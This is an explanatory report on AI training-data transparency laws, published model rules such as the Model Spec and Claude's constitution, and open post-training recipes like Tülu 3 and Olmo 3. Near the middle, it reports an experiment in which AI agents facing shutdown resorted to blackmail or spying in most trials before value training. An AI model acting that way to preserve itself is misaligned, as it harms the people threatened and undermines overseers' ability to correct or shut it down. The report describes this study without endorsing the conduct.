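Large developers were slow to comply with the duty to publish summaries of their training data. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reviewed the five summaries they could find in March 2026, and none came from a leading developer. Small open projects such as Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus had met the requirement easily, which made it hard for rich companies to argue that it was too difficult.

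Far more summaries appeared once the Commission could impose fines. On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries. Later that month the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the requests about transparency and copyright went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks. Other requests, about safety and security, went to different developers. By 2 December the Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. MiniMax was the only Chinese company the Lab had found with a summary in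 August, but by December ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek had also published them.

The summaries vary widely in quality. The Lab grades each from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. Apertus and the French company Pleias's models are near the top. All 14 graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic got D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4 got D+ on both measures. IBM, which did so well in the Transparency Index, has four Granite models on the list of missing summaries. That list is preliminary, but it suggests a company can be open with researchers who ask and still neglect a legal duty.

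In its August review, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Several companies used phrases such as "may use", which leave it unclear whether they took a step at all. The answers about synthetic data were similarly vague, which matters a lot because post-training now relies heavily on such data. Even a summary with a high grade could omit labelling instructions, because the Lab assesses summaries against the template, which doesn't cover them.

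### California's AB 2013

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, whether free or paid. Developers must post documentation on their websites, including a high-level summary of the datasets they used (California Legislature, 2024).

The law covers post-training because it defines training to include fine-tuning, as the National Law Review points out. The EU's duty does not single out labels, but this law requires developers to describe the types of labels in any dataset that has them. A developer could probably meet this requirement by stating that people chose the better of two answers, without explaining what "better" meant.

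OpenAI's filing shows how little disclosure the law can produce. The company published a short document called "Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111". The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that it touches on each of the 12 kinds of information the law lists but names no specific dataset. It mentions broad categories instead, such as public information, data from business partners, data from users or human evaluators, and synthetic data. A reader learns that human evaluators supplied some of the data, but not what OpenAI asked them to reward.

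Anthropic's filing follows the structure of the law more closely but is just as general. The business news site PYMNTS reports that the rest of the industry is watching the two documents as informal guides to how much disclosure is enough. If nobody challenges them, other developers have little reason to disclose more.

### China's rules on labelling

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require developers to write clear, specific and workable labelling rules, train their labellers, assess the quality of the labelling and check samples for accuracy. During an inspection, regulators can require a developer to explain its labelling rules and the sources, scale and types of its training data. A national standard on the security of data annotation, GB/T 45674-2025, has added technical guidance since November 2025, but its GB/T prefix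 means it is recommended rather than legally required.

These rules go further into post-training than anything in the EU or California, but they don't let the public see the instructions. The instructions must also comply with the rest of the Measures, which require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The state therefore gains influence over how models behave, while users and independent developers gain almost none because they can't read the instructions.

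### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. To qualify, a developer must release the model's weights, the code used to train and run it, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected and processed it, and how it was labelled. The developer must also list any data that others can download or buy, but doesn't have to release the training data itself.

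The Initiative defends this compromise mainly by arguing that developers can't lawfully share some data. A hospital might train a useful model on patient records that it could never publish, and the law on sharing copyrighted text differs between countries. If the definition required all the data, such models could never count as open source, however much else their developers released.

Critics reply that this abandons the purpose of open source. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software, objected that the definition doesn't ensure the public can reproduce how a system was built. Programmers can study and change open-source software because they have the same source code as its authors. Someone with only a description of the training data has to trust the developer about what the data contained, and can't remove or relabel individual examples.

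The compromise is easier to defend for alignment data than for pretraining text, because old comparisons are less useful to a group with a different base model. But a description of the data is a poor substitute for the data itself when someone wants to check whether labellers followed the rules. Privacy is also a weak reason to withhold comparisons that contractors made on invented prompts. Developers are more likely to withhold those because of a supplier's contract or to keep an advantage, and the definition still allows it.

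Most prominent open models don't meet even this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data information the definition asks for. The same report praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code, so the standard is achievable, at least for a publicly funded project with access to supercomputers. Users seem to put little pressure on other developers to do the same, since models with disclosed training data account for a falling share of downloads.

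## Can outsiders shape or check a model through its labelling instructions and published rules?

The best-known public labelling instructions for an assistant are still those OpenAI released with InstructGPT in 2022. They explain some of that model's behaviour, but OpenAI also shaped it in ways that were not in the written rules.

### What OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers

OpenAI asked labellers to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave examples of each. For instance, a helpful answer addressed the question the user meant to ask and didn't assume that "football" meant the American game. If the aims conflicted, truthfulness and harmlessness usually came first. Labellers could still prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, but not in "high stakes" fields such as lending, therapy, or medical and legal advice. In borderline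 cases, OpenAI told them to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

The tenant's question about eviction is a request for legal advice, so the exception wouldn't apply. A labeller who thought Answer A was even slightly less accurate than Answer B would probably have had to choose B, which sends the tenant to an advice service.

However, OpenAI used these rules for its final evaluation. Its rules for labelling training data put helpfulness first. Ouyang and colleagues printed only evaluation instructions in their paper, so a reader who mistook them for the training rules would get the priorities backwards. OpenAI also revised the instructions throughout the project, as it found confusing passages and changed its mind about what to measure.

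OpenAI chose its labellers partly for agreeing with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and OpenAI looked for about 75 percent agreement with the researchers' judgments. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI made the final choice subjectively. Of the 19 labellers who later answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 percent each, followed by American, at 17 percent.

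A second group of labellers was not screened and produced no training data. They agreed with one another about 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than the screened group, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. This is some evidence that the results didn't depend on the particular people OpenAI had picked. But both groups came from the same suppliers, so the comparison is little guide to how people elsewhere would have judged.

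Ouyang and colleagues openly described whose preferences the model had learned. The labellers supplied the judgments, but the researchers wrote the instructions and settled unusual cases in a shared chat room. Customers supplied most of the prompts, and the customer waiting list began with OpenAI employees, which biased it towards their networks. An outsider who reads the instructions today can't see what the researchers decided in the chat room.

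Still, the instructions can help explain a model's faults. When someone asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model hedged like this partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts. An outsider with the same instructions could have made the same guess and suggested a fix. Ouyang and colleagues didn't test the guess by training a second model under different instructions, and they called for more research on how instructions affect behaviour.

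Few developers have since disclosed as much. Chalkidis found that they usually explain the format of their comparisons but give few details of how they select and train labellers. They also rarely explain which aim should take priority when two conflict, although this guidance is the most useful part of the InstructGPT instructions.

### The Model Spec and Claude's constitution

Leading developers now publish behaviour documents instead. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, released in May 2024, was close to a set of labelling instructions. RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* (2024) describes it as a guide for the labellers and researchers who create fine-tuning data. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions*, Lambert saw that version as a descendant of the InstructGPT instructions and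 argued that publication lets people know what to try to change.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a chain of command in which each rule has a level of authority. Nobody outside the company can override root and system rules. Developers and users can override the levels below, and context alone can override guidelines, the lowest level. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. A housing charity that builds an advice service on OpenAI's models could learn from the Spec which rules it can change and which it has to accept.

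OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations that their instructions don't address. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style guidance because it holds that style should depend on the user.

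Anthropic writes its constitution for Claude to read and warns that other readers may find it odd, whereas OpenAI writes the Spec mainly for people. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced an earlier list of standalone rules with a version that explains the reasons behind its principles, so that Claude can apply them to unfamiliar cases. Anthropic calls the new constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Both companies have waived their copyright in these documents under the CC0 licence, so anyone may copy, alter or sell them without asking.

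The constitution also affects training more directly than an ordinary policy would. According to Anthropic, Claude uses it to write synthetic training data, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) lists example conversations and rankings of answers among that data. The constitution therefore partly serves the same purpose as InstructGPT's labelling instructions, with Claude replacing the contractors.

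OpenAI is less specific. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". Different behaviours need different training methods, and OpenAI leaves the recipes out because they may change while the intended behaviour stays the same. That is a fair reason to keep recipes out of the Spec, but it doesn't justify withholding them altogether.

Both companies also have rules that they don't publish in full. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec omits some internal policy distinctions, and the 2025 version refers to "detailed policies" beneath the main principles. OpenAI can also insert system messages that outside developers may not see. Techzine reports that Anthropic gives Claude additional guidelines on topics such as outside tools and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Anthropic's constitution covers its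 main general-access models but not some specialised ones. Neither company releases its current labelling instructions, the rubrics its graders use in training, or most of the data it makes from these documents.

The unpublished rubrics could matter a great deal. Suppose a published behaviour document tells the model to give useful answers to legal questions, but a grader's private rubric takes off a point for any statement about the user's own case. The model would learn mostly from the rubric, which a tenant asking for legal help could not read.

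### The xAI leak

The press has occasionally obtained such private rules. In February 2025 *Business Insider* published "Inside Grok's war on 'woke'", Grace Kay's report drawing on internal documents and interviews with workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI calls the people who write and judge answers for its Grok model "tutors". In its training material, xAI warned them about "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" and listed subjects they should avoid unless the user raised them, including racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism. Some workers told Kay that the approach seemed to favour right-wing views.

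People will disagree about whether these were good rules, but Grok's users couldn't debate them until the leak because they didn't know the rules existed. Musk's public description of Grok as a truth-seeking model didn't indicate which subjects the tutors were to avoid.

In May 2025 xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, the background instructions the model receives when it runs. It did so after an unauthorised change to a prompt made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The published prompts let outsiders catch that sort of change, but they don't show what tutors rewarded during training. xAI's Transparency Index scores show the same gap.

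Leaks are a poor substitute for publication because they depend on workers who risk their jobs, and they show the rules at only one moment. Kay's documents also can't show how much the tutors' judgments changed Grok. Measuring that would require the labels and a way to compare models trained with and without them.

### Rules from people outside the companies

Researchers have tested more directly whether rules written by outsiders produce a different model. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and add their own.

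The researchers then removed duplicates, kept the statements with broad support across groups of voters, and reworded them as principles for choosing between two answers. Roughly half of the ideas in this public version overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The public version put more weight on balanced, objective information and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

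Anthropic trained one small model on each constitution by the same method. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age, disability and race. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, people found them equally helpful and harmless, and their answers to political survey questions were similar. So the new rules changed the model's behaviour only modestly, which isn't surprising when half of the ideas were the same and the method filtered out anything divisive.

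Anthropic later used a principle on disability rights from the experiment for Claude 3, but the company chose which principle to take. OpenAI also decided what to adopt when it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), respondents mostly agreed with the document, and the company made some changes where they didn't. These respondents were reacting to rules that OpenAI had already written, while the American participants in the earlier experiment had at least started without a draft.

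People who work with open-weight models don't need a company's permission. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) gave three small models, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, a choice of 11 characters, including a humorous one, a caring one and a malevolent one. The researchers wrote a short constitution for each character, as a list of first-person statements about its traits, and then trained each model in two stages:

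1. A stronger model answered a set of prompts in character, with the constitution in view, and the model in training answered the same prompts without it. Preference training then pushed the second model towards the first set of answers and away from its own.
2. The newly trained model wrote reflections on its own character and held conversations with itself. The researchers used these texts for supervised fine-tuning.

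To measure the change, Maiya and colleagues offered each model pairs of traits, asked it to adopt one without revealing which, and had another model infer the choice from the reply. Across many choices, the models' preferences moved clearly towards the intended character. The new character also persisted better than one set by a system prompt when a user tried to talk the model out of it, and general ability barely declined. They released their code and data.

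This is stronger evidence than Collective Constitutional AI that outsiders can shape a model through written rules, because the whole process is open and needs no human labellers. But a humorous manner is easier to teach and detect than a consistent policy on when to give legal advice, and the models were far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

Another experiment suggests that the explanation around a rule can matter as much as the examples. Chloe Li and colleagues, in an Anthropic fellowship programme, first trained open Qwen models on synthetic documents discussing the values the models were supposed to have, then on examples of behaviour. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a test in which two identical models were given the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie de Meaux. The model trained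 on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values later favoured pro-American policy positions, while the one trained on documents that attributed them to affordability preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

A group that had only the cheese examples could therefore train on every one of them and still get a model with different values from the original. But a group with a public constitution could write its own explanatory documents. In a more serious test, an AI agent learns that it is about to be shut down and could resort to blackmail or spying. Training on such documents reduced harmful behaviour from 54 to 7 percent in one Qwen model and from 68 to 5 percent in another. Documents that gave reasons worked better than lists of rules. However, Li and colleagues haven't tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of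 post-training.

### Criticism and testing

Public rules make detailed criticism possible. OpenAI keeps a public log of changes to its Model Spec, and after the October 2026 update the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He objected that OpenAI had moved the rule on controlling side effects, such as deleting files during a task, from root level to user level, where a user can override it. OpenAI had also removed passages asking the model to love humanity and be curious, which it described as cutting style guidance. Mowshowitz's main complaint was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the rules allow in hard cases. This makes it harder for outsiders to hold OpenAI to the document, because they can't easily show that a rule has been broken when its meaning is clear only in easy cases.

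OpenAI reports that public feedback has led to many changes. Its own staff approve all of them, though, so critics can influence them only through argument.

Outsiders can also test a model against its published aims. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that OpenAI released for this purpose in March 2026. The set has 596 prompts covering 225 requirements in OpenAI's Model Spec. In one test, a developer has told the model to reply only with a single haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The model complies with the Spec if it writes just one. A grading model reads the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric, then scores each reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

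GPT-4o, released in 2024, passed 72 percent of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent, and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute figures too seriously. The prompts are simple everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model, there are fewer than three per requirement, and the older models were tested on rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. OpenAI wrote the rules, the questions and the marking scheme, and the grader was its own GPT-5 Thinking, the model with the highest score. But because the tests are public, a university or consumer group could rerun them with another company's model as grader and add harder questions.

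A failed test is harder to interpret. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind the document, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training may also have taught the wrong behaviour by accident, missed the situation, or produced the right answers for reasons that don't carry over to new cases. When OpenAI published the October version, it said its current models didn't yet fully reflect the document, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. So if ChatGPT refuses to discuss the tenant's notice period, the tenant can show that the refusal breaks a published rule, but can't tell whether a private rubric caused it or nobody at OpenAI had thought of the case.

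A pass is also ambiguous, because the model may have learned the behaviour from the published rule, from an unpublished one, or from ordinary text during pretraining. To tell which, an outsider would need to see the rubrics and a sample of the training data, and ideally compare two copies of the model, one trained with the rule and one without. With Maiya and colleagues' release, outsiders can make such comparisons on small open models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic can make them for ChatGPT and Claude.

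The same gap limits what people can do with a copy of the rules. The CC0 licence lets a rival developer adopt the whole Model Spec, but the developer would still have to supply its own base model, prompts, graders and judgments about unusual cases. Its model would have the same stated aims as OpenAI's but, as the cheese experiment suggests, might behave quite differently.

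## Can outsiders build a competitive model from published data and recipes?

Outsiders can build useful models from published data and recipes. In 2024 a non-profit started from one of Meta's base models and roughly matched the results of Meta's own post-training. Groups that also build the base model in the open are further behind. The developers of Marin Snowball, released in October 2026, estimate that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size, and closed models are even further ahead.

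### Post-training on Meta's base

In November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, published *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the first open recipe to cover modern post-training in detail. Ai2 started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and released everything it added, including prompts, answers, preference pairs, graders, code and settings. At the time, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data.

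The team began by reviewing public datasets by hand to choose prompts, and ended up with about 940,000 for supervised fine-tuning. They left out ShareGPT, a popular collection of ChatGPT conversations, because the people who posted them had never agreed to their use in training. They also left out Nvidia's HelpSteer2, which contains prompts from ShareGPT. To fill gaps, the team had GPT-4o write maths, coding and instruction-following problems from the viewpoints of about 250,000 invented people, which kept it from repeating the same few problems.

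The team then removed test questions from the training data, because a model that has already seen a test gets a misleadingly high score. They searched for runs of eight tokens that a training prompt shared with a test question. If more than half of a test question's tokens fell within such runs, they counted the question as leaked. Cleaning one public maths dataset this way removed 11.3 percent of its examples. Anyone who trained on the original dataset would have had inflated scores, perhaps without knowing it.

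For supervised fine-tuning, the team mostly kept existing answers by people or strong models and had GPT-4o write the rest. They also retrained the 8-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out one part of the data each time. Without the maths data, its score on school maths problems fell from 76.2 to 64.1. Without the safety data of about 111,000 prompts, its safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, but most of its other scores barely changed. So a group like the housing charity could probably replace the examples of what to refuse without damaging the rest of the model.

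In the next stage, preference training, four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen answer, and a random lower-rated one became the rejected answer. The final sets had about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The team also took prompts from existing preference datasets, including HelpSteer2, and generated new answers and judgments for them. Models trained on the new pairs did better than models trained on the originals, which is some evidence that published prompts are more useful to a new developer than published judgments.

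Instead of training a reward model on these pairs, the team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the assistant directly. If c is the chosen answer, r the rejected one, and |c| and |r| their lengths in tokens, the loss for one pair is

−ln σ( β · ln[π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)] / |c| − β · ln[π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)] / |r| ).

As before, x is the prompt, π is the model being trained and π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The two models are identical at the start, so the expression in the outer brackets is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 0.1 per token and lowers that of the rejected answer by 0.05 per token. With β at 5, as in the final runs, the expression comes to 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.39. Dividing by length stops long answers from counting for more because they have more tokens. DPO suits small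 groups. In one comparison it took about 4 hours on one machine, while reinforcement learning against a reward model took 28 hours on two and scored slightly lower.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 30,000 prompts with checkable answers. Half were maths problems, and half were instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs. A program gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. This raised the 8-billion model's score on school maths from 84.3 to 87.6 but left the 70-billion model's overall average unchanged at 76.2. (Lambert's textbook gives rougher figures for these two stages.)

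Ai2's 70-billion-parameter model averaged 76.2 across 12 tests, against 74.1 for the version that Meta had tuned from the same base. The 8-billion and 405-billion models had similar leads. But the 70-billion model owed its lead to two tests, one of safety and one in which a language model judges chat answers. On the other ten, Meta's version was ahead by an average of 0.3 points. Changing only the random seed for supervised fine-tuning moved the average between 70.0 and 72.6, a wider range than the 2.1-point lead over Meta. Ai2 also chose the tests and adjusted its data to do well on them. The result is best read as a draw, which was still impressive for a recipe that anyone could download. The scores are now dated, since Ai2 compared its models with closed ones such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

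Much of the fine-tuned models' ability came from their base models. When the team gave the same fine-tuning data to several base models, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on competition maths and Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4. A version of Qwen with extra maths in its pretraining scored 56.4, beating a Llama model ten times its size, which scored 53.7. A group with the whole Tülu 3 recipe therefore still relied on Meta or Alibaba for much of its model's performance, and neither company had released its pretraining data.

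### Building the base as well

Ai2 had its own base models too. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a family that it released with all of its training data, and Olmo 3 followed in November 2025 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe four steps:

1. Pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text.
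2. "Midtraining" on another 100 billion tokens of selected text, with many maths and coding problems.
3. Training on 50 or 100 billion tokens that include long documents, after which the model can take in about 65,000 tokens at once.
4. Post-training through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

Ai2 released the data for every stage of training, along with the code, the logs and copies of the model saved during training. The midtraining data affects the model's behaviour as well as its skill, because it includes example instructions and written-out reasoning. A developer that released only its post-training data would leave out this earlier influence on behaviour.

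Training Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This estimate leaves out salaries and the experiments on smaller models that produced the recipe. Post-training took only nine of the 56 days, even though Ai2 ran each stage several times to find good settings. In December 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 after continuing the reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 GPUs, which would cost about $226,000 at the same price. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the extra training added more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and more than 5 on competition maths.

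The finished model was competitive with Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size. It scored 78.1 percent on a 2025 maths competition, compared with Qwen's 70.9, and 68.1 on IFBench, compared with 37.3. But it scored lower than Qwen on coding problems, with 83.3 against 90.2, and on graduate-level science questions, with 57.5 against 67.3. Ettinger and colleagues trained it on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used, which may explain some of the gap in knowledge.

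Open pretraining data also helps researchers interpret results. In some experiments on open-weight models, reinforcement learning raised test scores even when the rewards were unrelated to the right answers. One explanation is that the models had seen the test questions earlier in training and needed only a little more training to recall them. Ai2 therefore released a separate set of reinforcement learning problems from which it had removed any overlap with Olmo 3's earlier training data, so that researchers can better tell learning from recall.

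Ai2 wanted other groups to be able to change Olmo 3 at any stage. There seems to be little public record of anyone using it to build a competitive new model, rather than just downloading it or experimenting on it.

### Data for agents

Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, need different training data from chat assistants, and developers disclose very little about that data. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenThoughts-Agent* that DeepSeek-V4's report, which is more than 50 pages long, covers the training data in two paragraphs. Their project, a collaboration between universities, companies and non-profits, released 100,000 training examples for agents in June 2026.

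Each example records another model, the Chinese GLM-4.7, working through a computer task, including its commands and the computer's output. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on these records, and its average score on seven agent benchmarks rose from 22.8 to 44.8 percent. The previous best model with open data, Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal, scored 40.9 percent after training on 264,000 examples. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line, the new model led Nvidia's by 26.2 to 25.1 percent, a difference within the margin of error. On a medical benchmark, it trailed Nvidia's model by 15 points.

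The project started from a version of Qwen3-32B that Alibaba had already post-trained on undisclosed data, because Alibaba never released the base model at that size. The 100,000 examples made it a much better agent, but Alibaba's training may still largely determine how it talks to users, what it refuses and how it answers political questions.

The project's experiments may prove more useful than the model. The team ran more than 100 of them, mostly by fine-tuning a smaller Qwen model on 10,000 records at a time and changing one choice:

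- **Source of tasks.** This mattered most. Across 95 sources, scores on Terminal-Bench ranged from 0.4 to 10.9 percent. The best sources included artificial software bugs and questions that people had posted on technical forums. Bug-fixing tasks mostly improved bug fixing, and the forum questions mostly improved command-line work, so a mixture of the best four did better overall than the top source alone.
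- **Choice of teacher.** The strongest model was the worst teacher. GPT-5.3-Codex beat the other candidates on the benchmarks, but a student trained on its records scored 3.7 percent on Terminal-Bench, while a student of the older GLM-4.7 scored 8.6.
- **Length of the records.** Dropping records with fewer than five turns improved results, even when the team kept the total amount of text the same.
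- **Number of different tasks.** Beyond about 30,000 examples, extra attempts at the same tasks stopped helping. The team then had a model rewrite 997 forum questions into more than 21,000 versions, and scores rose again.

A newcomer could not have guessed most of this. Each fine-tuning experiment took about 160 GPU-hours, so another group would have needed some 16,000 GPU-hours to repeat the whole set. Publishing the results, including the failures, saves others from repeating the experiments, which releasing the weights alone would not do.

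Reinforcement learning helped as well, but only after some fine-tuning. A small Qwen model that went straight to reinforcement learning solved 1 percent of software repair tasks. For a model that had first learned from example records, reinforcement learning raised the score from 24 to 36 percent. The best training tasks were short programming puzzles with automatic tests, very unlike the long repair jobs in the benchmark. Raoof and colleagues tried this only on a model with 8 billion parameters and tested no base models outside the Qwen3 family, so other groups can't assume the lessons will carry over to a larger model or one such as Olmo 3.

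### Development in public

Marin, an open laboratory funded by the non-profit Open Athena, shares its plans, experiments and training runs on GitHub as they happen, and anyone can join the discussion on Discord. Its model Marin Snowball, released on 29 October 2026, has 67 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. Marin pretrained it on 10 trillion tokens.

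*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) traces how Marin arrived at the released version. The family tree contains 14 post-trained models with 15 connections between them. The steps included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a form of preference training, and merging the weights of several models. Marin produced more than 100 post-trained versions, and most of them got worse on at least some tests. Most technical reports present a tidy sequence of stages and leave out this trial and error, which another group would need to know about to avoid the same dead ends.

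Snowball was also the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford University. At Berkeley, Harshit Varma used a fine-tuning method that made it better at command-line work, and Donghyun Lee worked on the reinforcement learning software and a coding version. Marianna Nezhurina, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, trained it to correct its own mistakes. These researchers did help build the model, but they belong to a small group of specialists. Nezhurina and Feuer, for example, both also worked on OpenThoughts-Agent.

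Feuer estimates that Snowball matches the quality of gpt-oss, an open-weight model family that OpenAI released in August 2025, and is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The comparison with gpt-oss uses each model's average rank across benchmarks, where rank 1 is best. Snowball's average is 8.13 and gpt-oss's is 8.93, so Snowball looks slightly better.

But a model can get a better mean rank by luck, because a few points either way on a few benchmarks will reorder models that are close together. The Nemenyi test, which Feuer uses, calculates how far apart two mean ranks must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. This critical difference is

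CD = q √[k(k + 1) / 6N],

where k is the number of models, N is the number of benchmarks, and q is a constant that depends on k and on how strict the test is. For Snowball's comparison the critical difference is 4.14. The gap between the two models is 0.80, less than a fifth of that, so the test can't say which is better. It doesn't show that they are equal either, since a true difference of two or three ranks could easily go undetected. Because N is under a square root, Marin would need about 27 times as many benchmarks to bring the critical difference down to 0.80.

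Feuer promised a full technical report in November, but it apparently had not appeared by early December. Until it does, outsiders have to piece the recipe together from GitHub and Discord, where Feuer says everything needed to reproduce Snowball is public.

Marin's next model has 535 billion parameters and finished pretraining on 18 trillion tokens on 5 November 2026 (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). Marin still has to post-train it, which will test whether methods developed on Snowball work on a model eight times the size.

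### K2 Horizon and Beam

Two other large releases in the autumn of 2026 were also described as unusually open, but they offered outsiders different things. The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of the university MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, launched K2 Horizon on 3 September, a set of six models ranging from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. MBZUAI (2026) announced that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methods. Reuters reported the same, and quoted IFM's founder, Eric Xing, as saying he wanted to set a reference point for "what a truly open model release can look like".

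The documentation posted with the models at launch described a more limited release. IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* page says that the final weights are out but that the data, the training code and the intermediate versions "will be released". IFM's *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B* page says the same of a smaller model, and IFM's *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF* page says that the 32-billion-parameter model was unfinished. The page for the largest model has headings for pretraining and midtraining data but none for post-training data. It also promises "training data/recipe", which could mean a description in place of some of the data. At launch, then, the largest K2 Horizon model was in practice an open-weight model. IFM may well release the rest, since it released the complete training data for a 70-billion-parameter predecessor, described in *K2-V2* (2025).

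Reflection AI, an American start-up, released the weights of its 501-billion-parameter model, Beam, on 16 October. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, reports that they came with code templates for fine-tuning, tools to measure how a change affects the model's abilities and safeguards, and a small companion model that speeds Beam up. Deutscher mentions no training data. The "recipes" in the headline are instructions for customising Beam and don't explain how Reflection gave it its original behaviour.

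| Release | Pretraining data | Post-training data | Recipe and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Kept secret by Meta | Released | Released |
| Olmo 3 | Released | Released | Released |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | Kept secret by Alibaba | Released for the final stage, but not for Alibaba's earlier ones | Released for the final stage |
| Marin Snowball | Public, according to Marin | Public, according to Marin | Public, but with no full report yet |
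| K2 Horizon, 375B (at launch) | Promised | Not listed separately | Promised |
| Beam | None reported | None reported | Templates for customising the model |

### Who can use the recipes

A university group or a small company can post-train an existing base model. The final runs for Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model took about 7,300 GPU-hours, or about $15,000 at the hourly price Ai2 used for Olmo 3. Those for the 8-billion-parameter model took fewer than 900 GPU-hours, or less than $2,000. The housing charity could pay for that, but it would also need an engineer who understood the recipe, money for new examples and judgments, and several attempts.

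Building the base model as well takes millions of dollars, but not always a large staff. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a training run that one person kept going on most days. Hall (2026) says in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin has grown from one full-time employee to ten in a little over a year.

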